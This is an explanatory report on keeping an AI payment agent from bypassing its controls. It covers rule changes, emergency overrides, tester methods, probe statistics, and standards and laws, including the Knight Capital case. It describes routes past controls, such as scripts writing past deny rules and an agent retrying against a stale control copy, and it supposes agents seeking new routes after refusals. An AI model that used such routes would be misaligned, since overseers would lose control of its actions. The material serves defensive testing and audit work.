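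Deny rules for particular folders stop Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognizes, but a script that opens files itself can still write to them. The operating system should therefore enforce this restriction. The invoice company can run the control under a different user account, or preferably on a different machine, and give the agent's environment no permission to change the control's files or stop its processes.

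Damaging a settings file can disable a control just as deleting the file would. Docker lets users add hooks as separate files in a folder, and if it can't parse one of them, it skips the file and logs a warning. An administrator's typing mistake could therefore remove the payment rule from the next session.

### Changing a rule, step by step

Suppose the invoice company is refitting its warehouse and wants to raise the limit for new suppliers from 5,000 to 8,000 euros. A sound procedure would have six steps:

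1. **Propose.** An employee writes down the exact change, the reason, the routes it affects and how to reverse it. The employee also runs last year's payment requests through the new rule and lists every decision that would be different.
2. **Review.** A second person, who doesn't need the change, examines the list. It includes a forged invoice for 7,200 euros that the old limit stopped and the new one would approve. The reviewer sends the proposal back, and the revised rule allows 8,000 euros only if a clerk has confirmed the supplier's account by telephone.
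3. **Sign.** The reviewer signs the final text and its version number with a key that neither the proposer nor the agent can use. The control accepts only signed rules with a higher version number than the current ones, so nobody can bring back an old, looser version.
4. **Deploy everywhere.** The company installs the rule on every copy of the control, including the payment tool's fallback policy.
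5. **Confirm the running version.** A new file on the disk doesn't prove that the process has loaded it. Each copy should report the version and digest of the rules in its memory. (Remote attestation can make such a report harder to fake.)
6. **Retest.** A tester sends payments just below and just above the new limit, then tries the routes that the change could have affected. An unconfirmed supplier's payment of 7,200 euros should still fail.

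The US standards institute NIST suggests rotating two-person approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion, according to guidance reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*. An agent may draft a proposal, but it should not count as one of the two approvers.

Skipping the fourth and fifth steps is most dangerous when the company tightens a rule. Suppose the refit ends and the limit returns to 5,000 euros for everyone, but one of the three copies of the control still uses 8,000. A payment of 7,200 euros to a confirmed new supplier has a one-in-three chance of reaching the old copy. If the agent tries *n* times and each request goes to a random copy, the chance that at least one succeeds is

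1 − (2/3)ⁿ,

or about 87% after five attempts.

Sessions that are already running can have the same problem. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, a session in auto mode stayed in that mode until the session ended, even if an administrator disabled auto mode in the meantime. From that version on, the session leaves auto mode when the new setting reaches it.

The control also needs retesting after software updates, even if the company hasn't changed its own rules. According to Docker's documentation in March, a call would continue after most kinds of hook script error. Now such an error in `pre_tool_use` blocks the call. The new behavior is safer, but a script that used an error code to mean "no opinion" will start blocking legitimate payments.

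### Emergency access

Some payments can't wait for a rule change. Suppose the control can't read a new invoice format and refuses every payment on a Friday evening. The electricity company will disconnect the warehouse freezers unless it receives 6,800 euros that night. The invoice company could handle this as follows:

1. **Name one person.** The finance director signs in with a personal account. A shared emergency password would not show who used it, and the agent must have no way to start the procedure itself.
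2. **Keep the scope narrow.** The director authorizes 6,800 euros to the electricity company's account. The control stays on for everything else.
3. **Set an expiry.** The authorization ends after 30 minutes, and the bank enforces the deadline, so it doesn't depend on somebody remembering to cancel it.
4. **Keep a separate record.** The system sends the details to a log that the director can't edit and alerts a second manager immediately.
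5. **Review it later.** On Monday, someone other than the director checks whether the emergency was real, confirms that the authorization has expired and asks the control's developers to support the new format.

The director should read the invoice itself rather than rely on the agent's summary of the emergency.

NIST's catalog of security controls allows overrides of this kind. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms* requires an organization to define the conditions and roles in advance, and gives a threat to human life as an example of a condition. SIMP's *NIST 800-53 Rev4* reproduces an older version of a related rule that has the system automatically remove or disable emergency accounts after a set time.

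Emergency access in hospitals shows how an exception can become routine. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's patient records and found that staff used the exception mechanism too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study, possibly the same one, in which staff had authorized themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records. Reviewing those 50,000 records at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours, so later review is a safeguard only if overrides are rare enough for someone to check each one.

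### When strict rules create unofficial routes

Staff who have to wait a week for a rule change may find another way to get their work done. A clerk at the invoice company might lend the agent a personal bank login, creating a route that isn't in the company's inventory. On this view, a strict procedure can make the control look stronger while more of the work bypasses it.

There is good evidence that inconvenience has this effect. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets in hospitals, links overrides to queues and to confusion about when overrides are allowed. Staff often used overrides when the need was not urgent, so medicines missed the pharmacist's check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing a coding agent as safe but "high-maintenance," because each new capability needs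 configuring. The alternative is a single flag that turns off every permission prompt.

The objection is weaker where staff can't build another route. If the bank requires a grant for every payment, lending the agent a login doesn't help, and the clerk has to complain or ask for an override. Both are better than a hidden route because the company finds out about the problem. But most companies have some checks that staff can switch off or avoid, and delay in those checks is a security risk.

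The objection applies more to slow and indiscriminate procedures than to a second reviewer. Two people should approve a change that lets the agent do more, while one person should be able to tighten a rule immediately and have it reviewed afterwards. Routine additions, such as a new conversion tool with no network access, can follow a standard the company has approved in advance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly suggests that low-risk actions proceed automatically and teams agree on which actions need approval and who checks their effects.

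The company can also measure how long rule changes take. If they typically take six days and overrides are rising, the company probably needs more reviewers or fewer changes that require review. When it discovers an unofficial route, it should close the route and ask what the person was trying to do. Punishing a clerk who admits to lending the agent a login would discourage others from admitting they had done the same.

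## How independent testers look for bypasses

The company needs people to look deliberately for bypasses that nobody will report, such as a credential that everyone has forgotten or a check that a programmer left out of one function. The testers should preferably be people who did not build the control.

Testers have five main methods.

| Method | What the tester starts with | What the tester gets | What it misses |
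|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of code and configuration | Source code, settings and permissions | Places where an action could take effect without a check | Routes outside the code and settings examined |
| Running every listed route | The inventory of routes | A record of which routes pass through the control | Routes missing from the inventory |
| Negative probes | Valid credentials and harmless test objects | Evidence that the target refuses unauthorized actions, or doesn't | Routes and variations nobody tried |
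| Injected faults | A test copy of the control and a list of failures | The outcome of each action during each failure | Failures nobody thought to cause |
| Reconciliation | The target's records and the control's decisions | Effects that have no matching decision | Open routes that nobody has used |

### Reading code for missing checks

Code analysis starts from a list of sensitive operations and the checks that should come before them. A program follows the paths through the code to each operation and reports any path without a check.

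The method goes back at least to *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002), which examines the Linux Security Modules framework. The framework lets administrators add their own access rules to Linux. Its developers had inserted calls to those rules, known as hooks, by hand throughout the kernel. A hook deep inside the kernel can check the exact object the kernel is about to use. But because the hooks are scattered, there is no single entry point where someone can confirm that every request is checked.

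The researchers used CQUAL, a tool that checks labels attached to the variables in a program:

1. They labeled each file, network socket or other controlled object "unchecked" at the point where a function first obtained it.
2. They changed the label to "checked" after a hook had authorized the object.
3. They marked every function that read or changed such an object as requiring the "checked" label.
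4. CQUAL then followed the calls between functions and reported each path on which an unchecked object reached a function that required a checked one.

A modified compiler and some scripts added the labels, because the kernel had far too many objects for anyone to label by hand.

CQUAL reported 524 errors in four parts of the kernel, most of them false alarms. Many involved functions that needed no authorization because they only counted how many programs were using an object or prepared a blank one. Excluding those functions left 126 errors.

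At least one error was a real flaw. When a program asked to lock a file, the kernel looked up the file by its number, ran the hook, and then looked up the number again before locking the file. Between the two lookups, another part of the program could make the number refer to a different file, so the kernel would check one file and lock another. The kernel's developers fixed the flaw. A test that only confirmed that the hook had run would have missed it. A payment tool that looks up the supplier's account number only after the approval has the same weakness.

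Zhang and colleagues also describe what their analysis could miss. It ignored global variables, which held fewer than 2% of the controlled objects, and one common kind of assignment could hide an unchecked object. It also assumed that programs could reach the kernel's other sensitive data only through the types of object on the list. Even if the analysis had found no errors, that result would have depended on the list being complete. *Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (2020) still includes missing hooks among the framework's possible faults.

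### Newer tools and the problem of intent

A missing check is easy to find only if the tester knows that the code should contain one. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs AI agents, found that fixed search rules worked well for flaws with a recognizable shape, such as a missing call to a named function, but poorly for flaws that depended on who was supposed to have access. A tester who doesn't know the intended policy can't distinguish code that lets the wrong person act from correct code. The invoice company's testers therefore need its written payment rules as well as its source code.

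*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a conventional analysis program, called the verifier, to find such flaws in web applications. The model lists every place where a request reads or changes stored data, along with the checks that seem to protect that data. The verifier then traces where the values in each check come from. Only the verifier can clear an access.

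One application shows why testers don't rely on the language model's opinion. Before deleting an access token, the application's code checked whether the user had permission to delete their own tokens. It never looked up who owned the stored token, so every user passed the check and could delete anyone's token by supplying its identifier. The language model cited this check as a restriction, and the verifier rejected it.

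The system, FLINT, found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 applications. The researchers confirmed each one on their own copy of the application with ordinary test accounts. In 40 cases there was no check, and in 41 the check examined the wrong object. Testing only whether a check existed would have missed those 41. *Beyond Sensitive APIs* (2026), a study of Android phone software, addresses this problem by testing separately whether any check covers the operation and whether that check is strong enough.

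FLINT also raises many false alarms. In a test on 69 pairs of code, each with a flawed version and its repair, it flagged 85.2% of the flawed versions and 27.2% of the repaired ones, averaged by project. Two general-purpose coding agents running the same language model did better on both counts. The one that better distinguished the versions flagged 91.9% of the flawed ones and 12.3% of the repaired ones. FLINT's advantage is that a mistaken claim by the model cannot by itself clear an access on the list. However, the verifier never examines an access that the model leaves off the list.

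*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program the researchers built to check MCP servers, which provide tools to agents. The program traces the code from each tool call to any sensitive operation. Many servers request authorization once, store the result and then act for whoever calls next. When the code alone doesn't show whether a stored authorization will work for another caller, the program sends a controlled call and observes the result. The researchers report insecure authorization in 2,846 of 6,137 servers, or 46.4%. An attacker would have to reach a particular server to exploit it, but at the invoice company that attacker could be another agent on the same network.

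Testers can analyze settings in much the same way. They collect the bank's list of permissions, the network rules, the agent's allow rules and the hook settings. They then draw the graph of routes and delete the control from it to see what remains connected. *AgentCap* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents that automates part of this analysis. The system works out which permissions an agent may hold at the same time and flags risky pairs, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send messages outside.

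Settings may not match the running system. In Anthropic's security exercises, for example, the machines were connected to the internet, although according to the instructions they were not. Testers therefore have to try possible bypass routes as well as check the settings.

### Running every listed route

The tester sends one harmless action along each route in the inventory. For the invoice agent, this could be a one-cent payment with a unique reference number to another account the company owns. The tester then looks for that number in both the control's log and the bank's ledger.

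| Control's log | Bank's ledger | What the tester concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Payment | The control handled this payment |
| Refusal | Payment | The payment went ahead despite the refusal |
| Nothing | Payment | The route misses the control, or the control failed to record its decision |
| Nothing | Nothing | Something else stopped the payment, and the tester has to find out what |

A failed one-cent test can be misleading, because if the nightly job skips payments below one euro, the route may still be open for larger amounts.

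*Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002), the companion study to the CQUAL work, tested the Linux hooks by running a modified kernel that recorded each sensitive operation and the hooks that had run before it. The researchers assumed that the developers had placed most hooks correctly, so they considered an operation worth investigating if its checks varied from one occasion to another.

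This approach exposed a setting that determined which process would receive signals about a file. A program needed authorization to change the setting directly, but two other operations could change it without that authorization. The researchers also found that an older version of a system call for changing a process's groups lacked the hook that the current version had. The standard software library no longer offered the old call, so they had to write low-level code to reach it. The bank's old programming interface could leave a similar gap.

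In a third case, the kernel checked permission every time a program read a file in the ordinary way, but not when the program read it through a copy mapped into memory. A program could therefore keep reading after losing permission. The Linux developers fixed the other problems but left this one. They decided that files needing a check on every read must not be mapped into memory, so the protection depends on somebody following that rule.

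Testing software by running it checks only the code that runs. One of the benchmarks that Edwards and colleagues used exercised only about 20% of the kernel's code. Son's test program for Governed MCP ran every branch of the functions on its list but nothing outside that list. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on operating system bugs, reports that static analysis can examine code that automated testing rarely reaches, but produces more false alarms.

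The invoice company's testers should also try each route in every system state where it is available. The recovery tool may be active only after an outage, and a hook that runs in one safety mode may not run in another.

### Sending actions that should fail

A negative probe tests whether the target refuses an unauthorized action. It needs a harmless object, such as a test account with a few euros in it, a made-up customer record or a file of invented secrets. Suppose the bank now requires a grant for every payment. The tester could proceed as follows:

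1. **Establish that the request works.** Send a one-euro payment with a valid credential and a valid grant, and confirm that the money arrives.
2. **Change one thing.** Send the same payment without a grant, then with a used grant, an expired grant and a grant for another payee.
3. **Check the target.** Look in the ledger for each payment instead of relying on the error message.
4. **Wait.** Check again after the nightly job and any automatic retries have run.
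5. **Clean up.** Return the money and cancel the test credentials.

The first step matters because a request can fail for a reason unrelated to grants. If the tester mistypes the account number, the bank will refuse every probe, including those it would otherwise have paid. The results will then look perfect even if a bypass exists.

Test objects can also give misleading results if the company treats them specially. An administrator may have exempted the test supplier from the usual limits, or the bank's test system may check grants when the real one does not. At least a few probes should run on the real system under the ordinary rules, for amounts the company can afford to lose.

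### Faramesh's probes and its coverage figure

Fatmi's Faramesh is a useful example because the paper reports both a list of blocked attempts and an overall coverage figure. Faramesh rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that two descriptions of the same action produce the same digest. It then decides whether to permit, defer or deny the action, and signs a record of the decision. The record works much like a grant, because the executor, the component that carries out actions, is supposed to reject any request without a valid signed record for that exact action.

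Fatmi reports these results:

| What the test tried | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool directly | 10,000 | 0 |
| Reaching a tool through different client software | 10,000 | 0 |
| Reusing an earlier approval for a new action | 10,000 | 0 |
| Using a decision made under an old policy | 50,000 | 0 |
| Sending one action many times from 64 workers | 1,000,000 | No action ran twice |

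Fatmi developed Faramesh and ran all the tests on one workstation, with an executor set up to enforce the rule and record what happened. The results are good evidence that this executor rejects the listed kinds of request, but they do not show that a company's bank or database would do the same, which is an assumption of the design.

The coverage figure is harder to interpret. The paper's formula is

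coverage = 1 − (executions without a valid record) / (all execution attempts).

If the executor blocked every unauthorized attempt, nothing would execute without a valid record and coverage would be exactly 1. But Fatmi reports coverage of 0.9987 with bypass probes included and 0.9993 without them. Taken literally, these figures mean that 13 of every 10,000 attempts executed without a valid record when probes were included, and 7 of every 10,000 when they were not.

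Fatmi attributes the lower figure to probes that never received a record, and the remaining gap to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests. The test program may have counted every attempt that lacked a valid record, including those the executor rejected. The figure would then depend on how many bad requests the test contained, and sending fewer would raise it without any change to the control.

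That explanation doesn't easily fit the published numbers. The first two kinds of probe in the table, which skip the normal path, total 20,000 attempts. For these to lower the figure from 0.9993 to 0.9987, the test would have needed about 33 million other attempts, far more than the table lists. The coverage figure may come from a separate run.

The other possibility is that some malformed requests, or requests sent during a fault, did execute. In that case the executor has a weakness that the table of blocked attempts doesn't show. The evaluation doesn't give the two counts behind the ratio, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right. An independent tester would ask for the original log and examine every execution without a valid record, because even one real execution would mean the executor had failed the test.

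### Causing the control to fail

Fault injection means deliberately breaking something to see what happens. The invoice company's testers could start with the failures described earlier, such as a control that is down, slow, overloaded or missing its rules. They should use a test copy of the control and a test account, because stopping the real control could interrupt payments.

For each failure, the tester sends one payment that the control would normally approve and one that it would refuse. If only the first goes through, the payment tool may be relying on a stored approval. If both go through, the tool is failing open. The tester then restores the control and checks the ledger again, in case the tool releases held payments without a new decision.

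In Fatmi's tests, Faramesh denied or deferred the action in all 200 cases of a timeout or an emergency stop. This supports the claim that Faramesh fails closed in those two situations. The result doesn't show what happens when a reply is garbled or contains an unfamiliar verdict. Cursor, for example, ran commands after receiving a valid "ask," a failure that timeout tests would not have detected.

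If the company's payment service crashes after paying but before recording the grant as used, it can pay a second time. Stopping the service at random will rarely hit that moment, so the tester should pause or stop it at each step from the decision to the final record.

Pausing a system can expose faults that ordinary use almost never triggers. The Linux file-locking flaw appeared only if the file number changed between two lookups a fraction of a second apart. Zhang and colleagues thought running well-behaved programs would not have revealed it. A tester who already suspected the flaw could pause the kernel after the check and change the number during the pause.

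Even a long list of faults will be incomplete. Two failures together may have a different effect from either one alone, and a test copy may not share the certificate or database whose failure would make all the real copies fail at the same time.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose each probe has the same chance, *p*, of getting past the control, and the probes are independent. The chance that all *n* probes fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

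(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of 10,000 probes succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3 in 10,000. The tester can reasonably rule out a much higher rate, but not a lower one. An agent that sent 10,000 more requests of the same kind could still get as many as three through on average.

The 200 injected failures leave more uncertainty, because 3/200 is 1.5%. Suppose the company's agents attempt about 10 actions a day while the control is down, as in the earlier example. If 1% of these got through, an unchecked action would take effect about every ten days. A control with that weakness would still have about a 13% chance of passing all 200 tests.

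Both bounds assume the probes are independent. If a program always gives the same answer to the same request, sending that request 10,000 times amounts to one test. Repetition is useful when something varies, such as the timing, the load or which server answers. If one of three copies of the control still has an old rule, a tester whose requests all go to the same up-to-date copy could get 10,000 refusals without detecting the old rule.

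The bound also applies only to the kind of probe the tester sent. Ten thousand refusals at the payment tool provide no information about the shell or the nightly job. If the company has six routes to a payment, the tester would do better to send about 1,667 probes along each. The bound for each route would then be about 0.18%, which is looser than 0.03%, but all six routes would be tested. It would be better still to send fewer probes and spend the time saved looking for a seventh route.

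Adding up all the probes would hide this difference. Fatmi's three sets of 10,000 could be reported as "0 successes in 30,000," with a bound of 1 in 10,000. That bound would apply only to a random mixture of the three kinds of probe, whereas an attacker would use whichever kind worked.

A company can also test its testers by planting bypasses for them to find. Yang and colleagues altered 33 repaired pieces of code so that the original attacks worked again, then checked whether each detector flagged them. Of the 31 altered pieces for which every detector gave an answer, FLINT flagged 24 and the two coding agents flagged 27 and 30. The invoice company could add ten harmless bypasses to a test copy without telling the testers where they were. If the testers found only six, their finding nothing in the real system would be less reassuring. Real bypasses may be even harder to find, since people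 can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

### Matching 12,480 payments with decisions

Testers use reconciliation to look for bypasses that have already happened. Suppose the bank's ledger shows 12,480 payments from the company's account in one month. The tester tries to match each payment with exactly one approval from the control, using the grant's unique number, the payee's account number and the amount. The tester finds matches for 12,471, which leaves 9 to explain.

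The match rate is 99.93%, the same as Faramesh's higher coverage figure after rounding. It means little until someone has examined the nine payments.

| Payments | What the tester finds | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The bank deducted its own fees | List bank fees as outside the control's scope |
| 2 | The finance director used emergency access | Match them with the separate override log |
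| 2 | The control approved them just before the month began | Match them with the previous month's decisions |
| 1 | The recovery tool paid an invoice a second time | Recover the money and close the route |
| 1 | No approval or override exists | Treat it as a bypass and investigate |

Seven of the nine are harmless, but the other two show that the control is not the only route to a payment.

A less worrying possibility is that the control approved the last payment but the decision was never logged. *AgentCap* points out that this can happen when software records decisions in a separate step and a logging call is missing. Its own design creates the decision and the record together, then includes the record's identifier in the signed token that authorizes the action. If the bank stores that identifier, the tester can look up each payment's record directly. A valid signed token at the bank would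 also show that the control had approved the payment, even if the log had no entry for it.

The tester should match individual payments, because totals can agree by accident. For example, if the control approved 12,480 payments but nine never went through, nine unapproved payments would bring the ledger's total back to 12,480. Matching by amount and date alone is also unreliable, since an unauthorized payment of 4,200 euros could match the approval for a different invoice.

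Approvals without matching payments need checking too. *Agenra* notes that a tool can fail after the monitor has authorized a call, leaving the outcome unknown. Some approvals will therefore have no matching payment. But if an approved payment is missing from this account, someone should confirm that it was not made from another account.

Checking a sample would probably miss the problem. If an auditor picked 60 of the 12,480 payments at random, the chance of including any of the nine would be about 4%. A computer can compare all the payments in seconds, so there is little reason to sample. People's time is better spent on the payments that don't match.

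The ledger has to be complete, so the tester should obtain it directly from the bank and confirm that the opening balance plus receipts minus payments equals the closing balance. The company also needs a ledger for every account the agent could reach.

Reconciliation also won't catch a forged invoice that the control approved, because the payment matches a recorded approval. And some effects leave no useful record at the target. A mail server can list the messages it sent, but if a program leaks a secret in some other way, there may be nothing to match. A month without unmatched payments shows that nobody used an unchecked route to pay from that account that month, but such a route could still be open.

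### What access testers need

A company might give testers only the agent's ordinary interface, reasoning that an outside attacker would have no more. If those testers make an unauthorized payment, they have proved that a bypass exists, without anyone needing to see the source code. Failing to make one is much weaker evidence that no bypass exists.

| Access | What testers can do with it | What happens without it |
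|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | Find old interfaces and unchecked paths that nobody uses | They have to guess which routes exist |
| Valid credentials | Test whether the bank refuses a payment because it lacks a grant | A refusal may only mean that the login was wrong |
| The target's logs | See whether a payment happened, whatever the error message said | They have to trust the replies or the company's account of events |

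An outside attacker is also a poor comparison for an AI agent. The invoice agent already works inside the company, with a shell and access to its files. Testers should have at least the same access, including any credential the agent could find, and enough time to try combinations of tools.

Testers who have the code still need test accounts on a working copy of the system and access to the records of what it did. FLINT can analyze an application without running it, but the researchers needed working copies and test accounts to confirm that the flaws were real. A tester with code and credentials but no access to the bank's ledger might record a test payment as refused and never learn that the nightly job paid it eight hours later.

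Giving testers this access creates new routes to the bank account. The company should therefore add the testers' credentials to the inventory, restrict them to test accounts where possible, and have them expire when the work ends. The few probes that use real accounts can also test the next reconciliation, which should list any payment a tester made without a grant as an unmatched item.

The testers should choose which routes to try, and the company should not preselect which of the bank's records they receive. Their report should list the routes and software versions they tested, the access they had, and every probe that succeeded. It should also list the routes they did not have time to try, so that nobody mistakes them for routes that passed.

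## What standards and laws ask for, and what outsiders can verify

Banks, customers and regulators may also want to know whether an agent can get around its control. They usually can't test the company's systems themselves, so they depend on standards, laws and auditors. Most applicable rules require a company to have a control, but few require it to show that the agent can't get around the control.

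### AC-25, a control that no baseline includes

NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, includes Anderson's reference monitor almost unchanged. The entry, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires the mechanism to be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing." The organization decides which access policies the mechanism must enforce, so the invoice company could choose "every payment from this account."

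NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a security failure would cause low, moderate or high damage. None of them includes AC-25, so a company could meet the high baseline without claiming that every payment passes through its control. NIST may have left AC-25 out because so few systems can meet the size requirement. A control that relies on a language model to judge actions would fail that requirement, however well the model performed, because nobody can analyze such a model completely, though the enforcement point could still be small enough.

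In 2025 NIST proposed overlays for single-agent and multi-agent AI systems. An overlay adapts the catalog to a particular technology, and one could call for AC-25 wherever an agent can move money.

### The argument that Common Criteria requires

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. The developer states what the product protects, a laboratory evaluates the product, and a government body oversees the result. Unlike a NIST baseline, the standard requires the developer to argue in writing that nothing can bypass the product's security functions.

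The evaluator receives:

- the security target, which states what the product claims to do;
- a specification of the product's external interfaces;
- the design;
- the security architecture description, which contains the argument about bypass;
- the user guidance;
- the source code or hardware design, if available.

For every available interface, the developer has to explain either how it uses the security functions or why it can't affect anything those functions protect. In the standard's example, an operating system checks permissions when a program opens, reads or writes a file. It also lets users create and change batch jobs, which run later. The developer has to show that these jobs go through the same permission check. An interface that only displays the time needs a short explanation of why it can't reach a protected file.

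The invoice company could write the same kind of argument about its nightly payment job. The argument has to show that each line in the file meets the payment rules, so "The job checks the file's format" would not be enough.

The evaluator also compares the documents. If the architecture description mentions an interface that is missing from the specification and the design, that part of the evaluation fails. This kind of comparison takes little effort and can reveal forgotten routes. A company could do the same by having two people list the routes separately and then comparing their lists.

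Common Criteria's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) for smart cards and similar devices* (2014) explains that the developer's argument supports the evaluator's own search for weaknesses but does not replace it. It also says that during startup, a function must not be available while the parts that protect it are inactive. Kubernetes' bootstrap gap would break this rule. If a card starts in a limited mode before it is ready for use, the developer must explain what prevents that mode's code from running later.

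Evaluators acknowledge that it is harder to check for something's absence than its presence. At lower levels of evaluation, they receive only a high-level design, so they can't be expected to analyze the protections completely. A certificate, like conformance to EBL-Core, also covers only the product, not the other routes in a company's system.

### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

The closest legal precedent for controlling automated actions comes from stock trading. Some US brokers used to let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identification without passing through the broker's checks, a practice known as naked access. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, 15c3-5, which requires brokers to stop erroneous orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. With a narrow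 exception, the broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control," so a customer can't loosen or skip them.

The first enforcement action under the rule concerned Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US stocks. Knight had a router that split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the problem began years before the loss:

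1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody retested the function.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on/off setting. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked.
4. On August 1 the setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without the counter, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

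In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled," but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them malfunction in the same way.

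Knight's controls against erroneous orders were in front of the router. The 212 customer orders passed through the systems that contained those controls, but the millions of orders the router created did not. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A check that refused any order taking the total above what the customer had asked for would probably have stopped the trading almost immediately. Single-use grants would protect the invoice company against a similar fault in its payment tool.

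Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after trades happened, and it couldn't stop orders. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. One account that collected unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router.

Knight's compliance staff reviewed the controls before the rule took effect and concluded they were adequate. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The review therefore had the same weakness as an inventory that starts from an agent's approved tools. Staff also disagreed about whether some later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

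Knight's chief executive then certified that the company had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found this insufficient because a company can have processes without having controls that comply. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The penalty was about 2.6% of Knight's losses from the accident.

### How well the comparison fits AI agents

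The case is a good precedent for where to put a check. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control between the last component that could create or multiply orders and the market. For the invoice agent, the equivalent place is the bank or a payment service that holds the only working credential. Knight also lacked a firm-wide limit that could stop orders automatically, and a company whose subagents share a budget needs one too.

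Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A broker's orders reach the market through a limited number of connections to exchanges and other trading venues, so listing the routes is manageable, but an agent with a shell may find routes that nobody listed. An order also has a price and a size, which makes many errors easy to define, whereas an email that discloses a secret may look like any other email. Knight's router repeated one fault and wasn't trying to complete a task, so a refusal would not have led it to look for another route, as it might an agent.

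The Market Access Rule also sets a lower standard than non-bypassability. It requires controls "reasonably designed" to prevent bad orders, so a broker could comply and still have an unknown gap. Financial incentives differ too. Knight bore a huge loss itself, although its trades also moved prices for other investors. A company whose agent leaks customer records may bear much less of the damage, and so have less reason to look for bypasses.

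### What AI laws require in late 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to change how a system behaves.

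The EU has postponed both duties until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). An agent that only pays supplier invoices probably falls into neither group.

Neither article expressly requires a developer to show that a system cannot bypass its oversight. A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight isn't effective if the system can avoid it. But a developer could cite a trained supervisor and a working stop button as evidence of effective oversight, and for most of the listed uses the developer assesses its own compliance.

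The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further on outside checking. It covers companies that build the most advanced models. A company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The public receives a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

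Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Crowell & Moring says it examines model risks and mitigations. DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the law, says it checks compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that it assesses the developer's internal controls for compliance.

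The narrower reading matters because each developer writes its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* lists topics the framework must cover, including whether mitigations are adequate, how the company protects unreleased models and how it responds to incidents. If a developer promises in its framework only that a monitor will review an agent's actions, an auditor could find full compliance even if some actions never reach the monitor.

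Cooley (2026), another law firm, considers the Illinois law part of a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but Knight's staff had confirmed that the existing controls worked as intended, and the router still had no adequate check on its output.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which the Illinois law generally follows, comes closest to addressing bypass explicitly. It requires large developers to describe in a framework how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It doesn't require them to prove that no bypass exists.

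California also enacted AB 1405, a bill on registering AI auditors, in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have enrolled auditors with a state agency and set minimum standards for audits required by other state laws. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that the governor signed a second bill on auditing and assessment at the same time. Standards for auditors can make audits more reliable, but another rule still has to specify what auditors must look for.

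| Rule | What it requires | Whether it covers bypass |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-25 | A mechanism that is always invoked | Yes, if the organization selects this control |
| Common Criteria | An argument about every interface, which an evaluator checks | Yes, within the product |
| Market Access Rule | Controls on orders before they reach the market, annual reviews and a chief executive's certification | Partly; brokers need reasonably designed controls |
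| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Effective human oversight and appropriate security | Not expressly |
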